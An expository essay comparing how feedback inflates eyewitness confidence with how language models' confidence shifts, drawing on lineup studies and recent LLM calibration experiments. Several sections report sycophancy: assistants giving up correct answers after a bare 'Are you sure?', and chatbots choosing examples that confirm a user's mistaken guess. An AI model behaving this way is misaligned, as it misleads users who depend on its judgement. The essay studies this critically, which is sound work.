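A witness may learn days after a lineup that she picked the suspect, and a prosecutor may ask about her confidence later still. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) tested whether such delays matter. In the study, 253 students watched a video of a man dropping a bomb down an air shaft, then saw six photographs that did not include him. Every student picked someone. The experimenter then told some students that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and gave the rest no feedback. The table shows how confident the students later said they had been when they chose.

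| Feedback | Feedback and questions on the first day | Feedback on the first day, questions two days later | Feedback and questions two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You identified the actual suspect" | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| The suspect was someone else | 49% | 45% | 37% |
| None | 37% | 44% | 44% (same group) |

Confirmation raised recalled confidence by 27 to 32 points, and a two-day delay made no reliable difference. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of delay, but the results provide no evidence that inflated confidence fades by itself.

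Telling these students that they were wrong had no reliable effect. In the original 1998 experiments, it lowered how certain witnesses remembered being. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), an earlier meta-analysis, found that it had smaller effects than confirmation. One possible reason is that mistaken witnesses who get no feedback are already unsure, so their confidence has less room to fall.

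Wells and Bradfield proposed that people don't store a clear memory of how confident they were. When asked, they work out an answer from what they now know. A witness who is told she picked the right man, for example, may reason that she must have had a good view of him. In 1999 they asked some witnesses to spend three minutes thinking privately about their confidence, view and attention before receiving any feedback. This largely removed the effect of feedback, presumably because these witnesses could now remember their earlier judgement.

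Asking witnesses whether feedback influenced them doesn't reliably show whether it did. In the 1998 study, 90% of those who had received feedback could say what they had heard, but between 52% and 90%, depending on the question, denied that it had affected their answers. In the 2003 experiment, 65% of the witnesses who received confirming feedback denied that it had affected their stated confidence. Yet among witnesses who denied any influence, average confidence was 26 points higher after confirming feedback than after contradicting feedback. Among those who admitted an influence, the difference was 29 points.

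Lebensfeld and Smalarz questioned witnesses more aggressively, as a defence lawyer might. All 64 who had received confirming feedback remembered it, and 78% eventually admitted that it might have affected how certain they said they were. Those who kept denying this were just as certain as those who admitted it, and both groups were more certain than witnesses who had received no feedback. A lawyer can therefore learn from a witness that she received feedback, but not how much it changed her confidence.

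### Larger effects on mistaken witnesses

Smalarz cites several studies, including the 2014 meta-analysis, in which confirming feedback inflated the reports of mistaken witnesses more than those of accurate ones. Such feedback therefore damages discrimination as well as calibration, because it narrows the gap in confidence that helps jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. If it raised everyone's confidence by the same amount, it would damage only calibration, and a juror could still trust more confident witnesses more, as long as she reduced all their figures by that amount.

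In Lebensfeld and Smalarz's experiment, confirmation raised the average recalled certainty of mistaken witnesses from 51% to 66%, and that of accurate witnesses from 75% to 84%. The gap between the two groups fell from about 25 points to 18. With 128 witnesses, this change in the gap was too small to rule out chance, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier pattern. Accurate witnesses may gain less partly because they start closer to 100%.

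### A second test of the same memory

Repeated questioning can raise confidence even if nobody reacts to the answers. Shaw and McClure (1996) staged an interruption in a classroom and then asked the students about some of its details several times over five days or four weeks. By the last session, the students were more confident in their answers to the repeated questions than to new ones, but no more accurate.

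A second lineup causes a further problem, because it shows the witness a face that she has already studied. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, a witness at a lineup compares each face with her memory of the culprit, which leaves her with a detailed memory of every face, including the suspect's. At the second lineup he will look more familiar even if he is innocent, and she may mistake her memory of him from the first lineup for a memory from the crime. This happens even if the police run both lineups perfectly.

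The signal-detection model from earlier shows how much a second lineup could matter. With a strong memory (d′ = 2), 31% of culprits and 0.6% of innocent suspects reach the match value that a witness requires for high confidence. If seeing a suspect in the first lineup adds 1 to his match value in the second, whether or not he is guilty, and the witness doesn't raise her criterion, 69% of culprits and 6.7% of innocent suspects reach it. Confident identifications of guilty suspects more than double, but those of innocent suspects increase about elevenfold.

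| Guilty suspects | Accuracy at high confidence, first test | Accuracy at high confidence, second test |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 98% | 91% |
| One in five | 93% | 72% |

*Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, a 2021 paper by Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett, called for an end to repeated tests of the same witness on the same suspect. It applied the rule to courtrooms as well as police stations, since pointing at the defendant during a trial is also an identification test. Loftus and Garrett had both co-written *Convicting with confidence*, the 2020 paper that criticised Wixted's testimony about confident witnesses. The two sides of that dispute therefore agreed that later tests are worse than the first, despite disagreeing about how far to trust it.

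The worked example assumes that the first lineup added exactly 1 to the suspect's match value. Under that assumption, a confident second identification still favors guilt, so the rule may seem to throw away evidence. In a real case, nobody knows how much familiarity the first lineup added, so nobody can correct for it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes the Texas murder case that prompted Wixted to assemble the team. In January 1998 a neighbour saw two men enter the house of Elizabeth Black, who was later found shot dead. She described one as a white man with shoulder-length hair, and after police hypnotised her to calm her nerves, she helped make a sketch that matched. Police then showed her a lineup of Charles Don Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, and similar-looking men. She picked nobody, but at Flores's trial in 1999 she confidently identified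 him. He was on death row when the paper appeared in 2021. Wixted regards her description and her response to the lineup as evidence that Flores is innocent, and attributes her later certainty to seeing his face in the lineup.

Wixted also says that nobody can decontaminate a memory once a test has contaminated it. But a reviewer can start a clean session with a model, so the equivalent rule would be to test the model on a suspect only once per session.

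### A model that can see its own answer

The latitude experiment mentioned earlier, from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), shows what can happen when a model does not start again. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers measured its confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, which they rescaled to improve calibration. They did not ask the model to rate its confidence, so it had no stated rating to refer back to.

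A second prompt repeated the question. In half of the conditions it showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it replaced the answer with "xx". The prompt also described advice from another model. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was hidden. The prompt gave the other model's accuracy as a figure from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. Two ways of showing the answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 conditions, and the model answered 2,000 questions in each.

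The switching rates mentioned earlier, 13.1% with the first answer displayed and 32.5% with it hidden, are averages across trials with different advice conditions. With the answer displayed, the model switched in 39.2% of trials where the advice contradicted its answer and never in the others. With the answer hidden, it switched 85.0% of the time after disagreement and almost never after agreement. The 32.5% average implies that it also switched in roughly 12% of trials when both the answer and the advice were hidden. The model had no new information in those trials, so the switches reflect random variation and small differences between the two prompts.

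Kumaran and colleagues call the preference for a visible answer a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who also tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. They ran further experiments to find out what caused it:

- The model might simply have been copying its earlier answer. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong one as the model's earlier answer. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own correct one.
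- The model might have trusted text in the prompt more than knowledge from its training. The researchers invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the evidence were both there. The bias was about as strong as before.
- The bias might have applied to any displayed answer. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, the bias disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

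The last result matters most for a reviewer, because an analyst who asks for a second opinion in the same conversation will get one that favors the first answer. If she needs to show the model its earlier answer, she could present it as someone else's, although this experiment tested that on only one small model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see. The team also tested a larger Gemma 3 model and a small DeepSeek model that could not follow the advice at all. All these models are now old.

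### How much disagreement should matter

To decide whether the model reacted too strongly, the researchers compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees. With two options, its confidence should become:

new confidence = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall 17 points to 63% (0.24 / 0.38), and it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%.

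When its answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement. At that average rate, a model that started at 80% confidence would drop to about 37% and switch answers. After agreement, Gemma's confidence rose only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

Under the formula, the new confidence falls below 50% only if c is lower than a, so the ideal observer changes its answer only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma often switched when c was much higher than a.

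| Stated accuracy of an adviser who disagrees | An ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking. Disagreement from a source with 50% accuracy reversed half of the answers in which the model had 77% confidence, even though the prompt stated that 50% accuracy was random chance.

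In most conversations the model can still see its first answer, so this overreaction and the choice-supportive bias push its confidence in opposite directions. The next table shows how many percentage points Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer displayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreement | +5 | +9 |
| Disagreement | −30 | +9 |

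When the model could see its own answer and then received disagreement, it ended up slightly overconfident. It gave the disagreement about twice the weight it deserved, but seeing its answer raised its confidence by more than that excess weight lowered it. A reviewer who challenges a model and gets a moderate confidence figure therefore can't assume that the model weighed her objection properly, because the figure may come from two errors that partly cancel out.

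### Objections from a user

The advice in those experiments came with a stated accuracy, which a reviewer's objection usually lacks. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested plain objections on 13 versions of small open models. Some had only been trained to predict text, and others had also received some or all of the training that turns such a model into an assistant. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

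This reply gives no reason and no alternative. The versions without assistant training mostly kept their answers, but the fully trained assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. They also gave up 6% to 52% of the fifth they had held most firmly, depending on the model.

Naming a wrong alternative did more damage. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", for example, the assistants switched to the wrong option in 61% to 100% of cases. All versions of the OLMo-2 assistant gave up all of their most firmly held correct answers. Qwen2.5 was an exception and kept about three quarters of its own. Abandoning a correct answer because of mistaken criticism is a false reversal. If the analyst asks "Wasn't it account 2?" and a model like these agrees, she has learned almost nothing about whether it was account 2.

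Yao and colleagues also explain why the number of reversals is a poor measure of how strongly a model responds to suggestion. They measure a model's lead, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's. If the probabilities are 80% and 5%, the ratio is 16 and the lead is 2.8. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 would leave this answer unchanged but reverse an answer with a lead of 1.

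Assistant training increased the models' typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20, while their accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. Trained models therefore often reversed their answers less when the suggestion came in the original question, even though it affected them as strongly as before training. A company that tests a model by counting reversals could mistake overconfidence for independence. The larger lead also makes it harder to talk the model out of a wrong answer.

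The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the reversal rates may not apply to current assistants. The experiment does show that resistance to a hint in the prompt doesn't guarantee resistance to a later objection. The assistants switched in 61% to 100% of conversations when the objection came after their answers, but in only 12% to 52% of cases when the same sentence came before the question.

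Researchers often blame this behavior on training that rewards answers people like. In one of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, however, the behavior was strongest after the first stage of assistant training, in which a model imitates example answers, and later training on people's preferences reduced it. Sahoo's attempt to produce overconfidence by rewarding agreement, described earlier, also had little effect, with calibration error almost as low as after ordinary training on correct answers. That was a weak test, because the model resisted the wrong answers it was supposed to accept, and because Sahoo measured its calibration on ordinary exam questions. A model could be well calibrated on those questions and still change its confidence whenever a user expressed doubt.

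### Neutral follow-up questions

Reviewers often ask for more detail without agreeing or disagreeing. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence changes as its own explanations accumulate in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 15 questions and then four follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" For comparison, each also answered the same questions five times in clean sessions.

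Claude's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini's by 0.1. Only Claude's change was statistically reliable, and it went against Harshavardhan's prediction that confidence would rise. Most of the drop came from five open-ended questions, on which Claude's confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. These questions had no single correct answer, so we can't tell whether the drop made its confidence more or less accurate.

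On factual and technical questions, the models started at 98% to 100% confidence, which left little room for an increase. The experiment was therefore unlikely to find the kind of inflation that Shaw and McClure found in students. One follow-up question also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which invites doubt.

The paper's larger claims, about calibration error, are hard to believe. Gemini's error apparently fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it answered the same questions again in a clean session. A clean session carries nothing over from the earlier answers, so an improvement that large probably comes from how the researcher scored them. The changes in stated confidence are more credible, but a test of 15 questions can only rule out a large, general tendency for these models to become more confident as they explained themselves.

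### Where witnesses and models differ

Confirmation is the main cause of inflated confidence in witnesses. The models' confidence in these experiments depended more on whether they could see their earlier answer, which supported their confidence, and whether someone disagreed with it, which reduced their confidence too much.

| Influence | Human witnesses | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Recalled confidence rose by 27 to 32 points in the 2003 experiment | Gemma's confidence rose about as much as it should have when its answer was hidden |
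| Contradiction | Little or no effect on recalled confidence | Gemma's confidence fell two to two and a half times as far as it should have |
| Repetition without feedback | Students became more confident but no more accurate | Seeing its own answer added 21 points for Gemma; neutral questions changed three newer models by about 3 points or less |
| Starting again | Nobody can remove the memory of an earlier test | A clean session removes it |

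The first two rows report slightly different measures of confidence. Wells and Bradfield asked witnesses how certain they had been when they made their choice, while Kumaran and colleagues measured how confident a model was after the advice. A witness who hears that the suspect was someone else may immediately stop believing that she chose correctly, yet still remember accurately that she had been 40% sure. So the experiments do not show that criticism lowers models' confidence but not witnesses'.

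These results also do not show that every change in a model's confidence is contamination. An adviser who is right 70% of the time provides real evidence, which a model would be wrong to ignore. The signs of a problem are a fall in confidence after disagreement that is much larger than the adviser's stated accuracy could justify, and any rise in confidence when the model sees its earlier answer but receives no advice. A witness's inflated memory of her certainty is simpler to judge, because nothing she learns later can change how certain she was at the time.

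The studies of models also measured confidence in different ways. Kumaran's and Yao's teams used token probabilities, while Harshavardhan used the confidence that models stated. In the memory experiments mentioned earlier, corrective feedback also lowered models' stated confidence, by an amount that did not depend on whether the answer was right. This is consistent with models reacting to criticism itself. None of these experiments measured both kinds of confidence before and after feedback, so a reviewer's objection may change a model's stated confidence more or less than it changes the token probabilities.

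### Whether praise would inflate a model

In the invented leak investigation, the model's confidence that account 4 was responsible rose from 85% to 95% after the analyst said that its answer fitted what she had heard. That raises the odds from about 5.7 to 1 to 19 to 1, so by Bayes' rule her remark would have to be strong enough evidence to multiply the odds by about 3.4. If the question were simply whether account 4 leaked the file, agreement from an independent adviser with 77% accuracy would be that strong, but the analyst had only a resignation and a suspicion to go on.

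The available experiments make it likely that her remark would raise the model's confidence, but they don't show by how much. When the first answer was hidden, agreement raised Gemma's confidence only slightly more than it should have. When the answer was visible, as it would be in her conversation, the model's confidence was usually above 90% already, so any extra effect of agreement would have been hard to see. Kumaran and colleagues therefore leave open whether models overvalue agreement in other conditions.

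Yao and colleagues found that every suggestion they tried raised the probability of the option it named. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor's opinion. An analyst who writes "account 4" approvingly might therefore raise that account's probability partly by repeating its name. But the suggestions came before the model answered and were mostly meant to change its answer, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of praise.

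Neither paper tests whether a model misreports its earlier confidence. If the conversation still contains the figure of 85%, a model can copy it, which a witness can't do. But software often shortens or summarises long conversations, and it may drop the figure while keeping the identification and the praise. A model asked how confident it had been would then have to infer an answer from what remained, much as Wells and Bradfield think witnesses do. In the analyst's case, the legal department would probably read the 95% in the summary as the model's confidence at the time the model examined the logs. That figure would be wrong whether the model had since become more confident or had misreported its earlier confidence.

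The analyst could adapt the 1998 experiment to test her own model. She would need cases with known answers, so that she could see whether wrong identifications gain more confidence than right ones. In each session, the model would name an account and state its confidence, and a script would save the number and delete it from the conversation. The model would then be told it was right, told it was wrong, or given no feedback. In some sessions, the script would then ask the model how confident it had been when it first answered, and in others, how confident it was now.

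An analyst could test the effect of feedback on a model's confidence better than Wells and Bradfield could test it on people. They had to compare groups of witnesses, because a witness who stated her confidence before the feedback would have remembered it, and their later experiment showed that such a memory largely removes the effect. With a model, the analyst can record its confidence before the feedback, remove every trace of that answer from the conversation, and compare it with the confidence the model reports later in the same session.

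## How reviewers weigh confident witnesses and confident machines

Confirming feedback usually inflates the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. This does more harm when the people judging the testimony can't tell that feedback has inflated a witness's confidence, and so don't discount it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that they usually can't tell, and people who use AI models have similar difficulties.

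### Belief in confident witnesses

Smalarz describes a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus in which 18% of mock jurors voted to convict on circumstantial evidence alone. When the case also included one eyewitness, 72% did. Even when the defence proved that the witness had very poor eyesight and had not been wearing his glasses, 68% voted to convict. In later studies, whether people believed a witness depended mainly on how confident the witness was.

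Relying on confidence makes sense as long as accurate witnesses are more confident than mistaken ones. In *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*, Smalarz and Wells (2014) tested what happens when witnesses receive feedback on their choice. Volunteers watched a simulated crime and picked someone from a lineup, which included the culprit for only some of them. Some then heard that they had picked the right person. All the witnesses testified on video to an interviewer who didn't know whether they were right or had received feedback. Other volunteers, the evaluators, watched the videos and judged whether each identification was accurate.

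| Feedback to the witness | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a believed witness is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 36% | 1.94 | 66% |
| Confirming | About 63% | About 63% | About 1 | 50% |

The likelihood ratio here is the share of accurate witnesses whom evaluators believed, divided by the share of mistaken witnesses whom they believed. The last column assumes that half the witnesses are accurate, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and a ratio of 1.94 raises them to 1.94 to 1, or 66%. After feedback, the evaluators' belief or disbelief was no more informative than a coin toss. A witness whom they disbelieved had a 32% chance of being right without feedback (30 / 94) and a 50% chance with it.

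American courts face a similar problem when the police have used a suggestive procedure. A judge can still admit the identification if it seems reliable, which is assessed partly by asking the witness how certain she was, how good her view was and how much attention she paid. Smalarz points out that feedback inflates all three answers, so the suggestion helps the identification pass a test meant to catch its effects.

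Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem either. Lebensfeld and Smalarz had 128 evaluators watch testimony with or without a cross-examination about the feedback. Most witnesses admitted that the feedback might have influenced them, but evaluators who heard this were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, since both can make the same admission.

### Recording witnesses before the feedback

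In 2015 Smalarz tested a possible remedy, filming witnesses as they answered questions about their identification before they received any feedback. Answering might fix a witness's original judgements in her memory and protect her from the feedback. The film might also let evaluators correct for any inflation in her later testimony.

The 240 witnesses, all students, watched a man at an airport swap his bag for another passenger's. They then learned that the bag he left behind contained a bomb and had to choose someone from six photographs. For half of the witnesses, the photographs did not include the culprit, so every choice was wrong. Half of each group then answered questions about their confidence, view and attention while a hidden camera filmed them. Next, some witnesses heard "Good job! You identified the suspect" and others got no feedback. All 240 then testified on video to a new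 interviewer.

Each of 162 evaluators watched four witnesses. Two had received feedback and two had not, and each pair included one accurate and one mistaken witness. One group of evaluators watched witnesses who had given no early statements. A second group watched witnesses who had given early statements, but saw only their testimony. A third group saw the testimony and then the early statements, with a written explanation that statements from the time of the identification might be more reliable. The table shows how often evaluators believed the witnesses, averaged over accurate and mistaken ones.

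| Early statements | Believed without feedback | Believed after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Not collected | 60.8% | 54.5% |
| Collected but not shown | 44.6% | 64.5% |
| Collected and shown | 43.5% | 56.4% |

The first row was supposed to reproduce the harm from the 2014 experiment, but feedback had no reliable effect on how well evaluators could tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Smalarz therefore couldn't test whether early statements protect against that harm. The result in the second row is not encouraging, since feedback made witnesses who had given early statements 20 points more believable.

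Smalarz tested whether a film of witnesses' early statements could correct evaluators' judgments, and it made no reliable difference. Across the last two groups, evaluators believed 60.5% of accurate witnesses and 44.0% of mistaken ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The film also contained useful information, since experimenters who didn't know which witnesses were right had rated the accurate witnesses' early answers higher. But feedback had raised belief in accurate and mistaken witnesses about equally in these groups, so the experiment can't show whether a film would help after feedback as damaging as that in 2014.

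Smalarz suggests two reasons why feedback had no effect in the first group. In 2014, witnesses answered written questions about their certainty and view right after the feedback, which may have fixed the inflated answers in their minds before they testified. The first group in 2015 skipped this step. This explanation fits poorly with the 2003 experiment, where delaying the questions by two days made no reliable difference. The other possible reason is that the 2015 interview was longer and included questions about details, such as how many people were in the check-in line. These questions may have led witnesses to rely more on their memory of the event and less on the feedback. They may also have given evaluators evidence that feedback doesn't distort. In earlier research, feedback did not reliably change witnesses' estimates of how long they had seen the culprit or from how far away.

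If the second explanation is right, a reviewer should spend less time asking how sure a model is and more on what she can check. The analyst could ask which log entries connect account 4 to the leaked file, then read them herself.

Several features of the study may also explain why the film failed to help. Evaluators saw it only after watching the testimony and forming an impression. The hidden camera's picture and sound were worse than the testimony video's. Evaluators had to remember the answers to about ten questions and compare them with the film, and nobody pointed out the differences.

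### Explanations for growing confidence

Mock jurors do react when a change in confidence is obvious. Smalarz summarises studies by Bradfield and McQuiston (2004) and Jones, Williams and Brewer (2008), who used transcripts of fictional trials. Jurors were more favourable to the defence when the witness was "positive" at the trial but had been "not sure" at the lineup, even if the defence lawyer did not challenge the witness about the change.

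But Jones and colleagues also found that jurors were more forgiving if the witness explained the change, for example by saying that she had been nervous at the lineup and had since remembered more. A sincere but mistaken witness can offer this explanation as easily as an accurate one, and jurors have no way to check it. Both studies show that jurors can become more doubtful, but because neither varied whether the identification was right, they don't show whether jurors doubt mistaken witnesses more than accurate ones.

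Jurors may also ignore the change. Nolo's *The Psychology of Eyewitness Identification* cites a 2020 study by Garrett and colleagues in which jurors gave the most weight to the witness's confidence in the courtroom, whatever she had said at first. An earlier lineup decision may be harder to overlook. Palo Alto University's *Evaluations of testimony of eyewitnesses who participated in multiple identification procedures* summarises research by Smalarz, Douglass and Chang in which telling people about a witness's previous decisions changed how they evaluated her.

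A model can also explain why its confidence has grown. If the analyst asks why it moved from 85% to 95%, it may write that a closer look at the download times strengthened the case. She is better placed than a juror because she can check whether the first answer already included the download times. If it did, the explanation gives her no reason to prefer the higher figure.

### Displayed confidence and reliance on AI

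*Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people often trust an AI system more when it displays high confidence, even if it is no more accurate. Displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an AI system's advice and then rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. Their average was about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Both this effect and the effect of whether the advice was correct were small, but correctness made less difference, about 5.8 compared with 5.7.

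*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident system remained more confident after they stopped using it. Telling people as they worked whether they were right reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

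*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined a different kind of confidence, based on how much testing an adviser had undergone. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants were told either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing was still under way.

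Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from the well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from the other. The public changed theirs 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more useful than the exact levels. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a label that predicted nothing, though preferring a well-tested adviser is sensible outside the laboratory. The public data date from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, so greater familiarity with AI could explain part of the difference.

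A reviewer who ignores the model's confidence can also make decisions less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a hypothetical example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose that each case has two possible diagnoses and that the system and the doctor make mistakes independently. They will disagree in 26% of all cases, made up of 18% where the system is right and 8% where the doctor is right. A doctor who overrules the system whenever they disagree will lower the accuracy from 90% to her own 80%. She can improve on the system only if she overrules it mainly in the 8% of cases where she is right.

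An AI system's confidence can help a reviewer find its mistakes only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems report how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, alongside each confidence rating. They base this partly on experiments in which pairs of people judged faint images together. Pairs with similar eyesight did better by sharing how confident they were, but when one partner was much better than the other, combining their judgements made the results worse. The proposal still needs testing with AI users, who may not know what to do with a sensitivity score.

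### How people read hedged wording

A model may write "probably" or "it appears that" instead of giving a percentage. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers with different degrees of hedging and give the lowest and highest probability the model seemed to attach to each. The ranges were 22 to 29 points wide on average, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers took weak expressions to mean higher confidence than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers took strong ones to mean lower confidence. The researchers excluded people who read the strongest or weakest expressions very differently than expected, so the full range of interpretations is probably wider.

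A percentage leaves less room for interpretation than a hedged phrase, but it isn't necessarily a better estimate. Terranova and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, models' percentages were less well calibrated than their hedged phrases.

Words such as "unlikely" may also imply different probabilities for models than for their readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both negative and positive expressions. If models also use the words this way in their own output, an analyst who reads that account 2 is an "unlikely" source may rule it out more firmly than the model's assessment justifies.

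The wording of human witnesses causes similar confusion. People judge a witness's confidence statement differently depending on whether she mentions a facial feature or just says that she recognised the person. Kelso, in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, found that AI assistance could remove this bias, depending on how useful people thought the AI was.

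Readers can also miss a correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. The responses were meant for a student who had included the false statement in a request for study resources. Such responses averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three corrected the false statement.

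English and German speakers rated a false statement as inaccurate only 29% of the time after reading responses that corrected it indirectly. When the response said outright that the statement was false, this rose to 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that mixed agreement with an indirect correction reliably changed ratings. The participants were paid volunteers reading about technical topics, and an analyst investigating a leak would probably read more carefully. Still, if her prompt wrongly states that account 4 copied the file to a USB stick, a polite doubt halfway down a long reply may not make her check.

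### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A common precaution is to have the reviewer reach her own conclusion before she sees the model's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests this offers only partial protection. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an AI system's estimate. For a given first estimate, each 10-point increase in the system's figure raised the final estimate by about 4.4 points. Giving the system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own would be reasonable if it were about as accurate, but the experts moved toward it whether doing so made their estimates better or worse. This effect was stronger under time pressure.

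People's confidence in their first answer also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a reasoning puzzle differed from an AI system's. Each one-point increase in the person's confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching to the system's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if she were one point more confident. The analysis took into account whether each answer was correct, so the result suggests that confidence made people less likely to switch whether their first answer was right or wrong. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people.

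The order in which people see information can affect their judgment even without AI. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing background information and an anchor, a number that can pull estimates towards it. Their estimates were on average 0.51 times as far from the anchor as the true value was when the anchor came first, and 0.68 times as far when the background came first, so the anchor had less influence when people saw the background first. These averages imply a larger effect than the effect size the paper reports, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

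None of these three experiments compared reviewers who judged first with reviewers who saw the AI's answer first on the same cases. Together they still make it likely that the analyst would judge more independently if she read the logs before the model's answer. Writing down her own conclusion first would also show how much the model's answer changed her mind. Without that record, she would have to rely on her memory of what she used to think, as Thompson did.

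### When the model agrees with the reviewer

When the analyst told the model that its answer fitted what she had heard, its stated confidence rose. The model's agreement can raise her confidence too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this effect with a number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

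The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. All the sequences in the first three rows of the table were supposed to follow the true rule.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
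| Default, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% failed to find the rule. Batista and Griffiths blame the choice of examples. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because people who used a chatbot told to praise them did no worse (11.8% found the rule). People in the random condition were more likely to drop out before giving a final rating, which makes the 57-point fall less certain.

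Mathematical analysis shows that even a perfectly rational person can become too sure of a guess when a chatbot picks examples to fit it. Suppose a user's guess is narrower than the true rule, so that 50 sequences fit her guess and 5,000 fit the true rule. The chatbot shows her 8-10-12, which fits both. If it had picked at random from the sequences that follow the rule, 8-10-12 would be 100 times more likely under her guess (1/50 compared with 1/5,000). A user who assumes this will multiply the odds she gives her guess by 100. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because she had told it her guess, it would have done so under either rule, and she should not change her odds. Across many users, the average belief in each rule stays the same, while each user becomes surer of the one she started with.

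The same thing can happen with real evidence. If the analyst asks what else points to account 4, the model may list a late login, a large download and a deleted folder. Each entry can be genuine, but a similar question about account 2 might have produced an equally long list.

The analyst and the model can then contaminate each other's judgments. Suppose the analyst is 60% sure that account 4 is responsible before she asks, and she treats the model's 85% as an independent opinion that started from even odds. Her odds rise from 1.5:1 to 8.5:1, or about 89%. If she also treats the later 95% as independent, they rise to about 160:1, or more than 99%. If the model had only repeated her suspicion, she should still be at 60%. Batista and Griffiths measured only the users' confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much people and models raise each other's confidence over a long conversation.

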